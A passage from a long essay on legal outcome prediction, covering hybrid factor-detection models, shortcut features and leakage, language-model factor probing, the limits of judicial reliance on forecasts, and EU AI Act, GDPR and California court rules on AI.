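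In *Scalable and Explainable Legal Prediction*, Branting and colleagues (2021) tried to reduce the work of labelling factors. People annotated a small sample of decisions on internet domain name disputes, and a program copied the annotations to similar sentences in the other decisions. *Annotated insights into legal reasoning* notes that Branting and colleagues claim good performance, but in a field whose decisions use fairly uniform terminology. Factors are easier to detect when the wording is uniform, but it is then harder to tell whether a program has learned the factor or only a stock phrase.

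Their user study tested a different tool, which predicted outcomes with a neural network and highlighted passages with high attention weights. Among 61 participants, the highlights did not demonstrably improve the speed or accuracy of decisions. The study gives another reason to doubt attention highlights, but it doesn't show whether explanations based on factors would help.

### Finding the factors in Strasbourg cases

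Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2022), in *Reasoning with Legal Cases*, proposed a similar division of work for the European Court of Human Rights, in which a neural network detects the factors and an abstract dialectical framework determines the result. They tested the detection step in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning* (2023), using the right to a fair trial under Article 6.

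To create the training labels, 27 final-year law students spent a week of evenings reading the Court's reasoning in 695 judgments. They marked which of 18 factors each case raised, such as access to a court, and whether the state had met the requirement. Agreement between students was moderate, at 0.55 for violations and 0.57 for the other cases on a version of kappa for more than two people. This limits how well anyone can measure the performance of a network trained on the labels.

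The factors belong to five broader issues, and 34 more specific factors lie below them. Mumford and colleagues trained a separate network for each of these 57 items, using 673 of the cases. The networks received only the facts section, not the reasoning that the students had read. The table gives average results in per cent:

| Level | Accuracy | Accuracy of the more common answer | F1 for items present | F1 of random guessing |
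|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 issues | 81.0 | 78.9 | 55.0 | 32.8 |
| 18 factors | 88.2 | 89.0 | 36.6 | 16.2 |
| 34 specific factors | 88.2 | 90.0 | 38.2 | 14.8 |

The networks clearly learned something, since their F1 scores are well above those of random guessing. But an F1 of about 37 can mean that only 37% of the factors a network reports are present and that it finds only 37% of those that are. Scores for the specific factors ranged from 0 to 75 and were lowest for the rare ones. A program, rather than the students, derived the labels for these factors from the level above, so the score of 38.2 partly measures agreement with the program's assumptions.

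The test was also easier than the task a rule layer requires. Mumford and colleagues combined "the state met this requirement" and "the state failed to meet it" into a single label. When a network predicts the factor for legal assistance, the prediction means only that the case raised the question of legal assistance. The framework can't produce a verdict without information on whether the applicant had a lawyer. The experiment therefore measures how well the networks identify the subjects in dispute, but not how accurate the complete system is.

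Detection errors would also add up in a complete system, as a lawyer's wrong answers do in the explicit Article 6 model. If each of the 18 detectors falsely reported a defect in 2% of cases, independently of the others, the system would wrongly find a violation in about 30% of cases with no defects.

### A valid argument from a false premise

Suppose the police in Kharkiv questioned an applicant with her lawyer present. In the training cases, the police had refused a lawyer to most applicants from that city, so the detector learned to rely on the city's name. It therefore reports the factor "no access to a lawyer" in her case. The rule layer concludes that she did not have the minimum rights of defence, and therefore that the state violated Article 6. The program prints an argument whose steps follow logically from the false premise that she had no access to a lawyer.

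An ordinary classifier with the same shortcut would also have predicted a violation, but without giving reasons. The hybrid model's argument is more persuasive, which makes the error more dangerous for someone who checks only the logic. But the argument also makes the error easier to find, because it includes a fact that can be checked against the case file, whether a lawyer was present, while the label "violation" alone does not. This advantage is lost if people use the system to avoid reading the file.

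Checking that the premise is true doesn't show whether the detector relied on the right facts. If the police did refuse her a lawyer, the argument is sound even though the detector relied on the city, but the detector may then fail for an applicant from Lviv whom the police treated the same way. To test for this, a tester could write four versions of the facts, pairing each city with the presence and absence of a lawyer. The factor should change with the lawyer's presence and stay the same when only the city changes. This test applies Steging and colleagues' method of testing one legal condition at a time to the factor instead of the verdict.

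The detector can also introduce outcome leakage. Mumford and colleagues acknowledge that their method categorises decided cases, because it takes the facts from finished judgments. If the Court writes "without the assistance of a lawyer" mainly when it is about to criticise the state, a detector can learn to treat the phrase as a sign of the Court's finding. A rule layer can't remove this information, because the factor is a legally proper reason for the outcome.

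### Language models as factor detectors

Language models have learned from far more text than the older detectors did, so they may recognise a factor in unfamiliar wording. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 of CATO's trade secret factors inside three open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Other language models wrote and labelled short passages, most of which expressed one factor. In one passage, a company kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. A person who checked 220 passages agreed with the labels on 217.

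Zhang and Ashley then trained a linear classifier to detect each factor from a model's internal numbers. On new passages, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every factor in every model, where 1 is perfect. But a classifier that used only single words and pairs of words was also nearly perfect. The models therefore contain enough information to tell these passages apart, but the result does not show that they represent the legal idea separately from its usual wording.

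A more specific reason for caution is that, in the smallest model, the same individual feature best detected both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant did reverse-engineer it". A defendant who bribed an employee for the information may be able to prove only the first. A detector that used this feature alone would often confuse the two factors. Classifiers separated them much better when they used five features per factor or all the model's internal numbers.

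Zhang and Ashley recommend testing on passages that change the legal facts but keep the wording similar. For instance, a passage could say that someone other than the plaintiff took the security measures, so that the factor no longer applies even though the word "security" still appears. They also recommend suppressing or strengthening a feature to see whether the model's answer changes, because a model may contain a factor without using it.

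A simpler detector is easier to inspect. *Computer-Assisted Creation of Boolean Search Rules for Text Classification* (2021) describes a program that helps a person write search rules, and tests it on tasks including detecting security measures in 172 trade secret cases. A search rule can miss unusual wording, but anyone can see whether it includes a company's name.

Other researchers put the argument rules into the prompt. *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (2025) has a language model play out a dispute over a new case. One side starts with a default outcome. The other may challenge it with an earlier case that ended differently, but only if the new case has all of the earlier case's factors. The first side may then defend itself with another precedent under a similar condition. If the first side can't uphold the default outcome, the model must predict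 the opposite one. With this method, no expert has to mark the factors in advance, but the language model must both extract the factors and apply the rules. Unlike a separate program, which would always enforce the condition on precedents, the model may break it and still write a fluent argument.

A language model could also draft the rule layer by translating a statute into logic. This would make explicit models less work to build, but a plausible formula can be wrong. The faulty condition for public hearings in Collenette and colleagues' model gives a different answer from the corrected one for three of the eight combinations of its three facts. A lawyer could check all eight in a few minutes. Twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, so someone would have to choose which exceptions and borderline cases to test.

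### Isolating the benefit of legal knowledge

A hybrid model often differs from its baseline in more than its legal knowledge. CASAM, for example, is described as using two LEGAL-BERT encoders, one for the facts and one for the rearranged text made from the triples. But the version without the constraint has exactly the same six scores as a single LEGAL-BERT, so the gain from 66.0 to 68.5 could come from the constraint, the rearranged text or the second encoder. A fair baseline would keep both encoders and both texts and remove only the constraint. Another version could connect random pairs of words instead of the pairs in the triples. If it did equally well, the choice of connections would not explain the gain.

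The same approach would work for statutes. A developer could replace each article's text with that of an unrelated article, keeping the same replacements in training and testing. The text would still identify the article but would no longer state what it requires. If the model scored the same as it did with the correct text, it was using the article as a label.

JPO comes closer to a fair comparison, because Kang and colleagues added its components one at a time. Ordinary reinforcement learning and a general weighting method raised the sentence score of a 3-billion-parameter model, already trained to imitate the four steps, from 0.391 to 0.466. Adding rewards for structure and consistency, and extra weight for legally important steps, raised it to 0.536. These legal components therefore account for just under half of the gain in sentencing and about three fifths of the gain in charges. Both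 shares include the effect of a reward for complete and sufficiently long reasoning, so they aren't due entirely to legal content. Shuffling the table that links articles to charges would be a stricter test.

Kang and colleagues also report that the finished small model outperformed GPT-5.2, which had a sentence score of 0.489. This doesn't show that legal structure can replace size, because the small model had trained on about 240,000 cases from the same source as the test, while GPT-5.2 had no training on that dataset. To separate the effects of legal structure and size, researchers would have to train small and large models on the same cases, each with and without the legal rewards.

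Expert labels are also extra data, and Mumford and colleagues' students spent about 216 hours producing them, not counting the training session. As a useful comparison, researchers could train an ordinary network to predict the outcome directly, with the same factor labels as an additional training target. The difference between this network and the full hybrid would show what the rule layer contributes. Researchers could also test the effect of spending the 216 hours on pairs of cases that differ in one legal condition, since cases decided by a single condition were such effective training material in the welfare benefit experiment.

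How a hybrid model compares with a purely data-driven one also depends on the test. On ordinary cases from the same court, a hybrid model that ignores the city may score lower even if it applies the law better, because the purely data-driven model can still use the city to predict outcomes. Paired cases can show whether the hybrid model applies the law better, and documents written before the decision can show whether it still predicts well without the judgment's wording.

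## When is it reasonable to rely on a legal prediction?

How accurate a model has to be, and whether it must give reasons, depends on who relies on it. A judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer have different duties and see different documents at different times, but most papers say only that a system could help "legal professionals", as Medvedeva and McBride complain.

| User | Accuracy needed | Reasons needed | Means of challenge | Harm from an irrelevant feature |
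|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer estimating prospects | Reliable probabilities from documents that exist before the decision | Helpful, but the lawyer gives the client her own | Comparing the forecast with the file, or changing a fact and running the model again | Bad advice about suing or settling |
| Person without a lawyer | The same, tested on accounts that such people write | Legal reasons in plain language | Someone to ask before a deadline passes | Dropping a good claim or pursuing a hopeless one |
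| Researcher studying courts | Better than simple baselines, with similar errors in the groups compared | Evidence of what the model relied on | Data and code that others can check | A false account of how courts decide |
| Judge or official | Correct in law, which may differ from past decisions | Legal reasons for this case | A hearing and an appeal | An unjust decision or a long delay |

### Advice, research and queues

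Suppose a client claims €50,000, a trial would cost her €10,000 whatever the result, and the other side offers €15,000. If *p* is her chance of winning, a trial is worth €(50,000*p* − 10,000) on average, which is more than the offer only when *p* is above 50%. A model estimates *p* at 60% because claims from her city did well in the past, but her real chance is 40%. The trial is then worth €10,000, so a lawyer who trusts the forecast and advises her to refuse the offer costs her €5,000 on average. If the model had predicted 90% when her real chance was 70%, advising a trial would still have been right. The lawyer therefore needs probabilities that are reliable near the point where her advice changes, and average accuracy doesn't measure that.

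A legally irrelevant feature doesn't always spoil a forecast used in this way. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, compare data-driven legal models to a program that predicts a storm's path over Lake Ontario from 10,000 earlier storms, without understanding the atmosphere. The name of a city may be an equally good predictor for as long as the pattern lasts. But they point out that people can change their behaviour quickly, while physical laws rarely change.

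Medvedeva and McBride consider legal reasons for a prediction desirable for lawyers, who should explain their advice themselves, but essential for people without a lawyer, who could not otherwise make sense of the output. The tool would also have to work with the information these people have before applying to the European Court of Human Rights, which is their own account of events and perhaps the judgments of national courts, usually in their own language.

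If someone pursues a hopeless claim because a model predicted success, the court's decision will eventually reveal the mistake. A wrong prediction of failure is harder to discover, because a person who drops a good claim never gets a judgment. The case also never enters the data for the next model.

A researcher needs to know what produced a correlation, but doesn't need reasons that a litigant could use. Aletras and colleagues found that the facts of a case helped predict its outcome, and took this as some support for the theory that judges respond mainly to facts. Pasquale and Cashwell object that the dataset left out applications rejected under the Court's largely procedural admissibility rules. The law settled those cases regardless of the facts, so leaving them out favoured the result. They also see a conflict between studying courts and selling predictions. An analyst who discovers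 that a court is biased against a group can publish the finding, or sell a tool that leads lawyers to turn away clients from that group.

Officials might use a model only to decide which cases to hear first. Aletras and colleagues suggested this for the Strasbourg court, which has a large backlog. For Article 8, on private and family life, their most predictive topic included the words "son" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell warn that such a system might put cases about sons before cases about daughters, or Russians before Poles. "Son" is only one word in the topic and might have little effect alone, but someone would have to test its effect before the court relied on the ranking. The court could also hear a random sample of low-ranked cases early, to find out how many strong complaints the model had ranked low.

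### Why accuracy does not justify a decision

Pasquale and Cashwell start from the principle in administrative and evidence law that irrelevant factors should play no part in a decision. A judge has to explain an important decision, and others can question or rebuke a judge who discriminates. If a model's output affects someone's liberty or property and nobody can say what the output was based on, that person cannot object to its basis.

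Hildebrandt (2023), in *Qualification and Quantification in Machine Learning*, distinguishes explaining what caused a decision from justifying it with reasons that are valid under the applicable law. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for automated decisions in general. Even a complete and faithful account of a model's calculations would only explain its output. It could still help the losing party, for instance by showing that the model had used the applicant's ethnicity.

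Justification matters because the meaning of a legal text is open to argument. Hildebrandt's *The mode of existence of text-driven positive law* describes how the parties argue for competing readings and an independent court then settles the dispute and has to justify the result in light of their arguments. If the Court finds that a state failed to explain a prisoner's injuries, the government can reply that it did explain them, but a prediction of "violation, 90%" contains no reasoning for it to dispute.

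Bex and Prakken (2021), in *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, reach a similar conclusion by asking what a judge learns from a prediction. Suppose that 80% of a model's predictions of "violation" were right on test cases. A judge might infer an 80% probability that a colleague would find a violation in the present case. That inference assumes that judges still decide on the same grounds, the mix of cases hasn't changed, and the model was right for the right reasons. Even then, the 80% figure describes a group of cases, and the judge has far more information about this case than the model's prediction.

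Their analogy is an urn with 80% red balls and 20% blue ones. Someone who knows only these proportions should expect to draw a red ball. But if the person who filled the urn put in all the red balls first, then the blue ones, and never shook it, the ball on top is probably blue. A judge who has read the file is like someone who knows how the urn was filled.

The same problem arises when some cases are easy and others hard. If a model is always right in 70 easy cases and right half the time in 30 hard ones, its accuracy is 85%, but its prediction in a hard case is no more reliable than a coin toss. The judge has to study a case to know which kind it is, and Bex and Prakken conclude that the judge can then ignore the prediction.

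That last step goes too far, because a judge may read the whole file and remain unsure, whereas the extra information in the urn example nearly settles the question. When the judge is unsure, a forecast could be some evidence of what colleagues would do, provided the model had proved accurate on similar cases. The argument does show that a prediction can't replace reading the file, and that a judge shouldn't treat it as a default to depart from only in special circumstances.

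Bex and Prakken raise a stronger objection: "Correctly predicting a decision is not the same as predicting a correct decision." A program that detects skin cancer does the same task as a doctor, and examining the cells shows which of them was right. A judgment predictor does a different task from a judge, because it is right whenever it matches the court's decision, even if the court misapplied the law. If every judge followed the model, its accuracy would rise to 100% even if no decision became more lawful.

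Aletras and colleagues tested their model on cases that were not used to build it, which makes one of Pasquale and Cashwell's arguments less convincing. Pasquale and Cashwell suggest that some combination of countless details, such as the size of the judges' buttons and what the judges ate for breakfast, would predict outcomes as well as the model did. With enough details, some combination will fit the cases used to find it, but most chance matches would disappear in other cases. The paragraph numbers in the Strasbourg data were a more serious problem because they reflected a real difference between two kinds of document, so they were also useful for prediction on held-out cases.

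### Can a well-tested forecast do without reasons?

It is often reasonable to rely on a legal prediction for private choices. Bex and Prakken, in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?*, accept that a gambler betting on court decisions might be well advised to use a model, because the gambler often knows nothing else about the case. A lawyer's position is between the gambler's and the judge's. She has the client's documents, and should ask whether the forecast already reflects their contents.

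Bex and Prakken also warn that the probability a model assigns to a prediction may be unrelated to how often such predictions are right. Researchers can test this, and Lera and colleagues' most confident forecasts of a win or a loss were nearly always right. The warning therefore applies mainly to models that nobody has tested this way.

The reply is harder to extend to judges. Bex and Prakken consider what would follow if research showed that judges make fewer mistakes when they always follow a model. They would see no objection in principle to relying on the model if a court's aim were to make as few mistakes as possible in the long run. A bank decides on loans this way, since it wants to limit its losses over all its customers, although each customer wants the bank to consider their own circumstances. Bex and Prakken think that most legal procedures put justice in the individual case first,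 and that changing this would be a choice of legal policy.

Relying on the model also faces practical obstacles. If judges always followed it, they would ignore the details of the case, which procedural rules very likely forbid. If they could depart from it, the reduction in mistakes might disappear. Legal mistakes would also have to be counted, which is hard because law has no equivalent of examining the cells. Appeals reveal some mistakes, but only in cases that are appealed.

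A model can also reduce mistakes overall while increasing them for some people. Suppose a court makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 cases and a model would reduce this to 80, but mistakes among the 100 applicants from one region would rise from 10 to 25. Those applicants would have a strong complaint, but without reasons for the decisions, they might never discover it.

Bex and Prakken would let judges use a system's legal arguments as they use a law journal, by weighing the arguments themselves and ignoring the system's prediction and accuracy score. A court would first need evidence that the arguments are usually sound and that judges decide better with them. Gathering that evidence requires ratings by legal experts and experiments with real users. Researchers in the Netherlands ran several such studies in the 1980s and 1990s with civil servants who decided on social benefits.

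In 2021 this excluded models that work from the text of a case, because they could not give legal reasons. Language models can now give them, but a judge would still have to check the case file for facts that the model's argument leaves out.

### Are human judges any better?

Human judges can also be swayed by irrelevant factors, and may write their reasons after they have decided. Pasquale and Cashwell quote a Wisconsin assistant attorney general who defended a sentencing algorithm by calling a judge's head "a black box, too".

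Hildebrandt replies with the example of a judge who convicts a defendant of murder because, the judge explains, his wife has left him and his breakfast was bad. The defendant need not worry, she writes, because an appeal court will overturn the verdict unless the judge also has legally valid reasons. The judge's motives matter for a different purpose, since a party can ask for another judge if this one seems biased.

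Her reply is convincing where the law allows only one answer, as when the evidence can't support a conviction. It is less convincing for sentencing and bail, where a judge in a bad mood can give valid reasons for a harsher decision that is still lawful. Legal reasons limit the effect of a judge's mood in these cases but don't remove it. The study of bail hearings found that different judges often decide similar cases differently.

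Judges are responsible for the reasons they give and can face an appeal or a rebuke. This distinguishes them from language models more strongly than the ability to give reasons, which critics of automated decisions also cite. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* quotes the legal scholars Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that humans are not black boxes because we commonly ask for their reasons, accept the answers and examine the decision on that basis. But we may accept a false answer, and language models can answer such questions too.

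A judge's bad morning affects that day's cases, whereas a shortcut in a model used by a whole court affects every case with the same feature, usually in the same direction. Models are easier to test, however, because a tester can change the city in a case and run the model again, while a judge asked to decide the same case again would remember it. Human bias is therefore a good reason to compare models with real judges rather than perfect ones, but not a reason to skip easy tests of the models.

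A prediction may also add to the judge's own biases. *Behavioral Biases and Judicial Decision-Making in Brazil* discusses anchoring, in which a number influences people's judgment just because they have seen it, and suggests algorithms as one possible remedy. But a forecast of "36 months" on the judge's screen could itself be an anchor. Bex and Prakken fear that judges would feel pressure to accept the predicted decision and would think less hard. Hildebrandt (2020), in *Code-Driven Law*, worries that software's "aura of objectivity" may sway them. These are expectations about how judges would behave, and only experiments with judges can show how strong the effects are.

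### European law in late 2026

The EU's AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts. Systems with a similar role in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. The European Commission's examples include a program that analyses the facts and the parties' submissions, finds the applicable law and drafts a judgment.

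In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement does not affect classification under the draft, so a court could not avoid the rules by having a judge sign the result. Another firm, ADVANT Nctm, describes an exception for certain systems that don't materially influence the outcome. A forecast shown to a judge to inform the decision would be unlikely to meet that condition.

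The entry on courts doesn't cover tools that law firms or applicants use to estimate a claim's chances, so it doesn't help people without lawyers, who most need a forecast to come with legal reasons.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, state how accurate the system is, and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for courts, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Leaseurope, 2026).

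Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A court could truthfully answer that a model had estimated the chance of a violation and that the judge had considered the estimate, without revealing that the estimate depended on the word "Kharkiv".

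The Act also doesn't require each predictive feature to be legally relevant. A party could argue that relying on the applicant's city harms the right to a fair trial, and that the developer should have found this when checking for bias. The Act does require training and test data to suit the system's purpose, which is an argument against testing a forecasting tool on finished judgments. Neither argument is certain to succeed.

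Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 entitles people subject to such decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Hildebrandt endorses the view that this information must be enough for them to contest the decision without taking a course in computer science.

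In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her personal data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

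Such an explanation could expose a shortcut, because it resembles the tests in which researchers change a city or a lower court and run the model again. But it concerns personal data, such as an applicant's home city, and the numbering of a judgment's paragraphs would be hard to classify that way. The company may also report only the changes that make its system look sensible, such as a higher income, and the customer may not know which others to ask about.

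A judge who reads a forecast and then decides has not made a solely automated decision. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, however, the Court of Justice treated the score itself as an automated decision because lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a forecast that judges nearly always followed. A separate EU directive covers criminal justice. Metikoš, in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, argues that a right to an explanation after the decision comes too late if nobody can explain the model, and that courts and developers therefore have to make the model open to challenge while they are building it.

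### Generative AI in California's courts

A statewide California rule required courts that allow generative AI (systems that produce text, images or similar content) to adopt a policy on its use by 15 December 2025. The policy must forbid unlawful discrimination, require staff to take reasonable steps to check and correct the output, and keep confidential information out of public systems. A court must disclose its use of AI only when a work it gives to the public consists entirely of AI output.

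The rule covers court staff, and judges when they are not deciding cases. California has a separate, advisory standard for deciding cases. A reasonable check of a draft might catch an invented precedent, but it would probably miss an irrelevant fact that had influenced the draft's conclusion. The rule doesn't require anyone to run the system on two versions of the same case. A classifier that produces only a probability seems to fall outside the rule.

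### What courts and prosecutors have disclosed

Reports of robot judges have often been wrong. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia was developing one, but Metikoš notes that the country's justice ministry denied this. He finds that courts mostly use AI to support human judges. That support can be extensive. For example, a Chinese system called Little Judge Bao gave judges fully written suggested verdicts.

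A British tax tribunal reported a more limited use of AI in *VP Evans and others v HMRC* (2025). Judge Christopher McNall had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise the documents in a dispute about disclosure, which he decided without a hearing. He wrote that he had treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate, and not used the program for legal research. He considered the case suitable because he did not have to decide whether anyone was honest. The parties therefore know what the program did and can challenge the judge's reasons, but they can't tell from his account how often such summaries leave out a fact that favours one side.

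Walia and colleagues, who developed bc2, the program that hides race from California prosecutors, disclosed much more about testing, including the program's error rate and how much information about race remained. The program is easier to test than a forecast because it removes information and doesn't predict anything. An independent test would be stronger evidence, since Walia and colleagues were testing their own program.
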